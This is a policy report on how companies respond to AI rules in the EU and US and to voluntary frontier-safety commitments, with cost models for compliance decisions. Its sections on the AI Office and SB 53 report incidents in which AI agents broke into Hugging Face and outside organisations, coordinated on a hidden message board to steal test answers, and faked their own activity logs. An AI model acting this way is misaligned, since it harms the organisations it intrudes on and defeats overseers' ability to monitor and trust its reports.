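*EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported in June that banks, which use AI to judge borrowers, welcomed the delay to the high-risk rules. From August, they still had to tell customers when a chatbot was answering. There is very little evidence that the delay led any company to stop work. AI CERTs, a training vendor, writes that some companies planned to slow their projects after the political news, but it names none and gives no source. In July the law firm A&O Shearman described the new regulation as the moment to move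 from monitoring to implementation (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This advice implies that some clients had only been monitoring, though the firm has a financial interest in clients moving to implementation.

There is better evidence of company activity on the transparency rules, which stayed in place. When they began to apply in August, more than 180 organisations had signed a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). OpenAI signed and has extended its hidden watermarks to audio, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reports. This fits the selective-compliance hypothesis, with companies working on the duty that has a date and leaving the other. But signing takes little effort, and nobody has published a measurement of how much content carries the marks.

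### Reward for waiting, or a necessary repair?

Critics of the delay can argue that a company that spent several hundred thousand euros to be ready by August 2026 would have had the same legal standing on 27 July as an otherwise identical competitor that spent nothing, and less money. Industry had asked for the postponement, and its length fell within the range that EAIF had requested. Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy, writes in ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* that the changes delivered for the business lobby. Some civil society groups saw them as a retreat from rights they had fought for.

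Defenders of the postponement reply that the duties could not sensibly have applied because the official European standards were late. Without them, each company would have had to decide for itself what counts as adequate accuracy, for example, and might have had to redo the work when the standard appeared. Lawmakers cited the late standards and the late creation of national authorities as their reasons. Yicai reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point, although the deadline had been August 2025.

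The choice of what to delay supports those who defend the postponement. Lawmakers who only wanted to please industry would have had little reason to add a ban, leave most transparency duties alone and widen the AI Office's supervision in the same text. But the standards and authorities were missing because public planning failed, and that does not make the outcome any fairer to companies that prepared on time.

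Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has postponed the deadlines without fixing this. Companies that agree with her have another reason to wait, because the duties themselves might become lighter.

### How believable is December 2027?

A company cannot tell from one postponement why lawmakers postponed, so the effect on the next deadline is less obvious than it looks. Imagine that it considers three kinds of legislator equally likely. A rigid one never moves a deadline. A practical one moves it only if standards are missing. A pliable one does the same, and also gives in to lobbying 40% of the time when standards are ready. Suppose too that there is an even chance of standards being missing when the next deadline approaches. The company's estimate of a delay is then

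(0 + 0.5 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.4,

where 0.7 is the pliable legislator's 0.5 plus 40% of the other half.

The 2026 delay rules out the rigid legislator. It does not distinguish the practical legislator from the pliable one, because both would have postponed the deadline when standards were missing. The estimated chance that the next deadline is also postponed rises to (0.5 + 0.7) / 2, or 60%. If the standards then appear on time, the practical legislator will keep the deadline, and the estimate drops to (0 + 0.4) / 2, or 20%. Publishing the standards on time would therefore do more than speeches to convince companies that the deadline will hold.

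The signs are mixed on whether the new deadlines will hold. The dates are fixed, and lawmakers wrote that the Commission should have supporting measures ready in time to avoid further delays. The Commission also seems to expect the duties to begin. In November it published a draft template for the fundamental rights assessment that some users of high-risk systems must carry out from December 2027, and it is taking comments until 15 January (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

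However, the 2025 staff document calls the Omnibus a "first step". A Digital Fitness Check, which reviews the combined burden of EU digital law, is meant to show where the Commission should propose further adjustments in the second half of its term, which begins in 2027. The Commission proposed the first delay about eight and a half months before the duties were due. A second proposal made equally far ahead of the postponed deadline would arrive in March 2027.

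### Twenty systems: prepare or wait

The Commission has estimated the extra cost of compliance at €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). A company with 20 such systems would pay about €480,000 to €800,000.

Suppose the company develops all 20 itself, will launch or substantially redesign each one after 2 December 2027, and has to choose in December 2026 between starting now and waiting to see whether the date moves. Assume that if it prepares now and the date moves, a quarter of the work has to be redone because the standards or duties have changed. If it waits and the date holds, rushed work costs 30% more. Leave out interest and fines. With C for the normal cost and d for the chance of another delay, the expected costs are

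prepare now: C × (1 + 0.25d)

wait: C × (1 + 0.3 × (1 − d)).

| Chance of another delay | Cost per system | Prepare now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | €24,000 | €504,000 | €595,000 |
| 20% | €40,000 | €840,000 | €992,000 |
| 60% | €24,000 | €552,000 | €538,000 |
| 60% | €40,000 | €920,000 | €896,000 |

If d is 20%, preparing now saves the company roughly €90,000 to €150,000. If d is 60%, waiting is cheaper, but only by €14,000 to €24,000. The two options cost the same when d is about 55%. The cost per system does not affect the choice because it multiplies both sides equally. The choice depends on how the wasted work compares with the cost of rushing, and the percentages used for both are invented. If rushing costs 50% more, preparing now is cheaper even when d is 60%.

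Suppose a company that waits also has a 10% chance of losing €1 million, through a fine or a product withdrawal, if the deadline is not postponed. At a 60% chance of delay, this adds €40,000 to the expected cost of waiting, which makes preparing cheaper again. So a company that still prefers to wait probably expects weak enforcement as well as a delay.

Most companies can already list their systems and find out which count as high-risk. That work does not depend on the standards, so little of it would be wasted. The rest could wait until the spring, when the Commission would make a second proposal if it repeated its earlier timing.

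The company could also launch early. Under the amended Act, a type of high-risk system lawfully on the market before the deadline can stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. The postponement gave developers sixteen more months to qualify for this exemption. The exemption is of little use for a product that the developer keeps rebuilding, but a simple credit-scoring formula might go unchanged for years. The postponed deadline gives companies a reason to launch such a product quickly, and a careful company that delays its launch for more testing could lose the exemption.

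### The Code of Practice

The transition was different for makers of general-purpose models. They have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could investigate and fine them only from August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. This gave them a year's grace period with a known end date, which Korean companies still lack. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

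The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice in July 2025 to show developers how to comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

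Signing a code gives a company less legal protection than complying with an official standard. Under the 2026 regulation, the codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. To show that it complies, a provider may still rely on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate. A company that does not sign has to show compliance in another way, and the Commission told such companies to expect more scrutiny (Euronews, 2025). Under the decision rule, signing lowers both the cost of proving compliance and the chance of an investigation. Meta, which did not sign, must have valued its freedom more than these benefits or expected the extra scrutiny to be mild.

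The Code is demanding on paper. One of its commitments requires a developer to say who oversees risk, who owns it, who monitors it and who provides independent assurance, and to give those people money, staff and computing power. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis with a checklist, appeared only in October 2026, fifteen months after the Code. A company could complete such a checklist and still overrule its risk managers, so the commitment is open to symbolic compliance. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society organisations similarly complain that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check.

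In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, describes supervision during the first year as "very cooperative". His account is first-hand, but his clients depend on good relations with the AI Office. Because the first year was a grace period, developers could infer little from the absence of fines about how strict the office would be.

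### Information requests, and perhaps investigations

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its new powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for the makers of the most capable models. Mätzler infers that the office now expects developers to have their documents ready and either to have signed the Code or to comply in another way. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish blog TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than thirty and describes two tracks, one on the safety of advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. The second is aimed especially at developers that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data. If that is right, the warning to uncooperative companies was meant seriously.

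The AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about security incidents even though both had signed the Code. In the summer, during testing, an OpenAI agent broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. Both companies disclosed the incidents themselves, but the AI Office found the documents they volunteered insufficient and demanded more, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November the Office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

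*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, which could open in December or January. The story comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and the Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. No developer has yet paid a fine under these rules.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). For a developer with sales of €20 billion, that is €600 million, so even a 5% chance of the full fine is an expected cost of €30 million. A recruitment agency with one high-risk system faces no such duty until December 2027, and the national authority responsible for enforcing it may still be barely set up by then. On 7 September, several countries still had no designated authority on the Commission's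 list of national contacts, according to *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026). The two companies therefore have good reason to read the EU differently.

The developers' estimate of p now depends partly on whether the Act covers testing before release. The Act exempts research, and both break-ins happened while the companies were testing models. Stanciuc reports that sources told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk, while legal experts doubted in October that the Act applies to them. If the Commission drops the cases on that ground, frontier developers will learn that the rules do not cover what happens inside their laboratories before release. A fine would establish that such incidents are covered, and would probably lead other developers to tighten their test environments.

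## The United States: federal promotion and state safety laws

In the European Union, the same institutions promoted AI, wrote the binding duties and later postponed them. In the United States, the federal government does most of the promotion, while states write most of the binding AI safety rules. The president cannot direct California's attorney general, who is an elected state official, but the federal government can try to have a state law struck down or replaced. A company therefore has to estimate how likely a state is to enforce a duty and how likely the duty is to stay in force.

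### Washington's case against state laws

In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration backed a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation, tied to federal broadband money, in a budget bill. The Senate defeated the moratorium, according to IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*. Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan* reports that the AI Action Plan, published that July, urges the government not to direct funds to states with "burdensome AI regulations", though it also says that Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass prudent laws.

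President Trump's December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), contains more specific instructions. It gave the US attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the commerce secretary 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on that list were to lose part of their remaining broadband money. The order names only one state law, Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination. But it also tells the commerce secretary to look for laws that make developers disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, and California's safety law consists mostly of disclosure requirements.

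The order could also affect enforcement of state laws. It tells federal agencies to consider giving some grants only to states that have no conflicting AI law, or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce one while the grant lasts. A state that signed would keep its law on the books but bring p close to zero, and companies would be right to take that into account. The order alone cancels no state law and gives companies no defence against one.

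State AI laws can be permanently cancelled only through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, and that would probably require an act of Congress. The order directed two presidential advisers to draft a bill that would preempt conflicting state laws but exempt those on child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI. Later proposals include a House discussion draft called the Great American AI Act and OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, both cited in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The country still had no comprehensive federal AI law by the autumn of 2026, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

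### What the states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, the same threshold as South Korea's safety duties. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model escaping its developer's control.

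With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of risk from its internal use of its models. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers.

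The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A developer with annual sales of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes. If fines were its only concern, it would not delay a profitable launch by a day to finish an assessment, even if it were certain to be caught.

An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after eight of California's members of Congress wrote to him calling the concerns behind it hypothetical. SB 53 left out both requirements. An analysis by the California State Assembly notes that SB 53 sets no particular standard for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. SB 53 also promotes the industry by providing for the planning of a public computing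 cluster, CalCompute, once the legislature supplies the money.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said large developers would have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The requirements take effect in January 2027. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The paper supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

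Colorado's 2024 law requires companies that build or use AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. These duties were due to begin in February 2026, but legislators moved the date to the end of June and have since amended the law. The federal government has also threatened the law.

### Publishing a framework and following it

According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to carrying out SB 53, the idea behind the law is that the state trusts developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Some of the guide's contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state's emergency office. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law provides no systematic way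 to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on press reports, tips from employees and suspicion.

OpenAI has complied, at least formally, with SB 53, California's AI safety law. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers four kinds of danger: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI promises in the framework to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each danger, and it links each tier to safety measures. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the model itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleges at least three violations of SB 53.

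OpenAI says it is confident it complies. It tested the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cyberattacks. It describes the newer document as an explanation of how its safety practices match legal requirements. The complaint is therefore partly about which document the results appear in. But there is also a substantive gap because, according to the Midas Project, the older policy includes no assessment of loss of control.

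The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February about OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argues in Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the model's "high" rating for cyber capability should have triggered safeguards against the model misbehaving. OpenAI rejected the accusation and said the wording of the framework, which it wrote and has to follow, was ambiguous, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

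SB 53 gives developers a reason to promise less, because it punishes a company for breaking its framework but sets no minimum for how demanding the framework must be. Each precise promise adds a possible $1 million violation, while a vague one adds almost nothing. Many frameworks already promised little before the law took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them in December 2025 against a list of good practices. The median developer scored 20% on risk governance and 17% on risk analysis. A developer that matched the best competitor on every criterion would have scored 75% and 39%, respectively. Some companies had also weakened commitments without clear justification. Since January, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. This makes weakening a commitment more embarrassing, but companies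 can still write vague frameworks from the start.

### An attack that nobody had to report

SB 53's first big test was the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a hidden message board that agents had set up, and 700 joined the attack. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Agents also faked parts of their own activity logs.

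On 10 August a deputy director of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Three of the law's four incident types require death, injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophe. The fourth, which sounds close to what happened, covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. SB 53 also did not cover the similar incidents that Anthropic and Meta disclosed.

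At the same hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Outsiders cannot yet check, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the emergency office must publish anonymised totals each year. Until then, the lack of public information could mean that companies have had no reportable incidents or that they have failed to report them. The missing audits under New York City's hiring law are similarly ambiguous.

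Companies published more than the law demanded, which counts against the idea that they did only the minimum. But OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the Hugging Face attack, because by its own account it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. Disclosure also let OpenAI limit the outside investigation. The researchers agreed to look at only 18 days and not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

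In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A company that expected the federal government to abolish the law soon would gain little from strengthening it, unless it wanted to look responsible or hoped California's wording would become the national standard.

### California turns to older laws

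California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53, although the unfair-competition law allows claims based on violations of other statutes. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate monitoring, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

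Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Giving up profits could cost far more than SB 53's $1 million per violation. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the attack. No court has ruled on the allegations.

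Other developers have reason to expect more enforcement. The lawsuit came eleven months after the president ordered a campaign against state AI laws, so his order did not deter the state with the most frontier developers. The laws listed on the lawsuit's title page apply to every business, so a federal bill aimed at state AI laws might leave them in force. A developer that had dismissed SB 53 because of its small fine now has to consider a court order that could change how it trains models.

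At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, including children. If companies comply selectively, they should take most care over protecting children, because states are suing over it and the executive order said not to propose preempting state laws on it. Comparing developers' spending on children's safety and on frontier risk before and after December 2025 would be an easy test, but nobody has published such a comparison.

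### Does the threat of preemption lead to minimum compliance?

Suppose a company would spend $2 million over three years to comply fully with a state law, and would expect $3 million in penalties if it did not comply and the law stayed in force. If h is the chance that Congress cancels the duty before the state imposes any penalty, the expected penalty is 3 × (1 − h) million dollars. Complying costs less only if h is below one third. At h = 0.4, the expected penalty is $1.8 million, so the company would stop complying, even if it thought the state's regulator was as strict as ever. A company could also publish a cheap document now and put off expensive testing until it knows whether the law will survive.

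OpenAI's record under SB 53 resembles this, with a framework in May and no risk tiers afterwards. But a $1 million cap on penalties and a regulator with no routine way to check compliance would also lead a company to do little, with or without the executive order. No similar group of developers faced the same law without a threat of preemption, so the effect of the threat cannot be separated from the effect of the law's weakness.

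The most direct evidence on managers comes from an experiment that predates these policies. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns and Intent to Adopt AI?*, surveyed more than a thousand managers in the United States and showed randomly chosen groups different proposed AI rules. Managers who read about regulation rated safety, privacy, bias and transparency as more important than managers who did not, and were less willing to adopt AI. They planned to spend more on AI strategy, including its ethics, and less on buying software and training staff.

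Managers were randomly assigned what to read, so the difference must come from the information. But the experiment measured stated intentions at companies that might buy AI, and frontier developers may think differently. It also did not tell anyone that a law might be cancelled. If news of a coming law makes managers care more about safety, news of its likely repeal may make them care less, or they may keep the new view. An experiment that showed some managers SB 53 alone and others SB 53 with the executive order would show which happens.

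### Does the strictest state set the standard?

A company that sells across the country can follow each state's rules separately or follow the strictest rules everywhere. Suppose following a strict rule nationwide costs $3 million a year. Following it only in California, and a looser rule elsewhere, costs $1.5 million plus $5 million to maintain a separate version of the product. The company would save $3.5 million by following the strict rule everywhere. If a separate version cost only $100,000, the company would follow the strict rule only in California.

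State laws on frontier models are good candidates for changing what companies do nationwide, because training a separate model for each state would make little sense and a test for loss of control concerns the model itself, wherever its users live. Laws on hiring software are unlikely to have this effect, since a national employer can choose to audit only the tools it uses on New York applicants. Some websites did the same under the GDPR, dropping vendors only for European visitors.

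California's SB 53 inspired the laws in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi. But SB 53 was not very strict. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. SB 53 states that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Because the companies had largely written the standard that spread, their compliance across states is little evidence of whether a state can make them do something burdensome.

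In January 2027, New York will provide a better test of whether state rules change how companies run their safety work. A team that can report an incident within New York's 72-hour limit can also meet California's 15-day limit, so it would be cheapest for developers to use New York's deadline everywhere. If they still take up to 15 days to report in California, the rules are changing only the paperwork they file in each state.

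### The price of a safety condition

The federal government also buys AI, and in 2026 it punished a supplier for insisting on safety conditions. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security. No AI safety law required Anthropic's conditions, so the case concerns the consequences of limits that a company sets for itself, like the voluntary pledges that frontier developers have made.

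Anthropic challenged two designations made under different laws. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, reports that in August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web, a technology news site. The ruling against Anthropic still stood in mid-November.

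The California ruling suggests that the government is not allowed to punish a developer for what it says about military AI. But in the other case, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Any developer that updates its models has that ability, so the reasoning could reach suppliers that have never asked for a limit, though the government used it against the one supplier that had. In the decision rule, q is negative for conditions of this kind because a developer that insists on them lowers its chance of federal business.

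In late February 2026, within hours of the government's break with Anthropic, Sam Altman, the chief executive of its competitor OpenAI, announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network. He said the agreement also ruled out mass surveillance at home and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If so, OpenAI took the business without giving up its stated principles, and the government objected less to the principles than to a supplier that could enforce them. The announcement does not show that OpenAI had planned to ask for stricter limits and backed down. Companies would be unlikely to publicize such a retreat, and no public study has compared the terms of military AI contracts before and after the designation.

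California's SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. An agency could therefore free a developer from part of the law by writing a conflicting term into a contract, without new legislation from Congress. No such contract is publicly known. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from lawful federal activity.

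### After the November elections

Until the November 2026 elections, a company could reasonably expect any federal AI law to override state requirements and put little in their place. Democrats then won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills blamed on data centres and children's use of chatbots. It expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

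*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, says AI probably didn't decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly and groups favouring safety did well. It judged strong federal legislation much more likely than before, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

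A bill that only abolishes state laws has little chance after January. In the earlier example, a company that lowers h from 0.4 to 0.2 expects a penalty of $2.4 million instead of $1.8 million, which makes full compliance worthwhile again. Preemption could still come through a bargain in which industry accepts stricter duties in return for a single national rule, but companies should not wait for one. CSIS found that the same four measures for frontier developers, including a safety framework, recur in American and foreign legislation. A federal law would probably include them too, so work done to comply in California would keep most of its value.

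Companies may also face closer scrutiny before any law passes. Members of Congress demanded OpenAI's records after the Hugging Face attack and got little. From January, Democrats will chair the committees and be able to issue subpoenas. A committee can ask why risk tiers promised in a framework never appeared.

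## Voluntary safety commitments by frontier developers

The Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on limits that no law required. Frontier developers have made many other safety promises without legal force, several at the request of governments. A company that breaks such a promise pays no fine, so F is zero in the decision rule and the main consequence is embarrassment. If government promotion of AI weakens compliance anywhere, it should weaken compliance with these promises first.

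### Three sets of promises

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced the first set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force, so the commitments were partly an interim measure ahead of binding rules.

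The British and South Korean governments obtained the second set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government published them as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral and one Chinese developer, Zhipu, now called Z.ai. According to MLex (2025), they promised to define when a severe risk becomes intolerable and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below that level. More Chinese companies joined in February 2025.

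Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the third set of safety commitments in December 2024. The China AI Industry Alliance (2024), an industry body that works under the guidance of the industry ministry, organised it.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | China, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories at first | 7 | 16 | 17 |
| Main promises | Test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, reward outsiders who find flaws, mark AI-generated images and audio, report on safety | Publish a safety framework, set limits on risk, stop if safeguards cannot keep a model within them | Set up safety teams, test models, protect data and infrastructure, disclose limitations |
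| Deadline | None | Framework due before the Paris summit of February 2025 | None |
| What outsiders could check | Bug bounties, watermarks, published reports | Whether a framework existed | Published documents about models |

In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) notes that the Chinese text borrows some wording from the Seoul commitments but leaves out the limits that developers must not cross. He suggests that such limits looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show it was embracing AI. If he is right, the government's interest in growth had weakened the Chinese promises before anyone signed them.

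### Who kept the White House promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scores 16 companies on what each had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

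| Company | Indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. The average score was about 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. The second-lowest average was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them.

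Wang and colleagues counted only what companies had disclosed, so a low score can mean that a company kept its work secret or that it did too little. Secrecy is a plausible reason for low scores on weight security, where a detailed description could help a thief, but a less plausible one for bug bounties, which work only if outsiders know about them. The study also has no scores from before July 2023, so it cannot show how much the companies would have done without the commitments.

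The evidence ends three weeks before President Trump took office, when the administration that had asked for the promises was still in power. By then the average company had documented only about half of what it promised, so a turn towards promoting AI cannot explain the gap. The White House had set up no way to monitor the promises, and this first comprehensive check appeared two years after the companies made them.

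### Grading the safety frameworks

The Seoul promise to publish a framework was easier to check. Twelve companies had done so by December 2025, when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored their frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, which makes it hard for an outsider to show that a company has broken its commitment.

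The Future of Life Institute published the newest scoring, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in July. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Readers can compare the index's grades for safety frameworks with each company's record on the Seoul promise.

| Developer | Signed in Seoul or later | Published a framework | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | B− |
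| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | C− |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | D |
| Z.ai | Yes | No | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D− |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F |

Z.ai and Mistral were more than a year past the February 2025 deadline for publishing a safety framework. Z.ai's chief executive has signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give the AI Office a framework, so it may have an unpublished one.

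The grades depend on the experts' judgement, and the institute is a campaigning organisation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff". The index may also underrate Chinese developers, because it assesses voluntary promises, while safety duties in China come mainly from the state. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges this, and says it is unclear whether companies are more likely to keep their own promises or to follow draft laws and standards not yet in force.

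*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) found that no Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them by October 2025. It also reported that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of the Chinese commitments in July 2025. A reader commenting under the article disputes this, saying that the second round was only a plan for future work and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed, in their own accounts, how they had carried out the first.

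### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic wrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before developers were asked for such frameworks in Seoul. The policy matched levels of dangerous ability with safeguards. According to a passage quoted in PC Gamer, it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models' abilities advance faster than the safeguards.

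On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise. It kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons regardless of what competitors do, but moved stronger safeguards, such as protecting model weights from hostile states, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. In exchange, it promised to publish nonbinding safety goals and to report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

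One reason Anthropic (2026) gave was that its tests could not clearly establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, so crossing one did not persuade other companies or governments to act. Another was that a single company could not afford the strictest safeguards, and some were not yet possible for anyone. Anthropic also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and wrote that policy had "shifted toward prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth". According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told *Time* that one-sided promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

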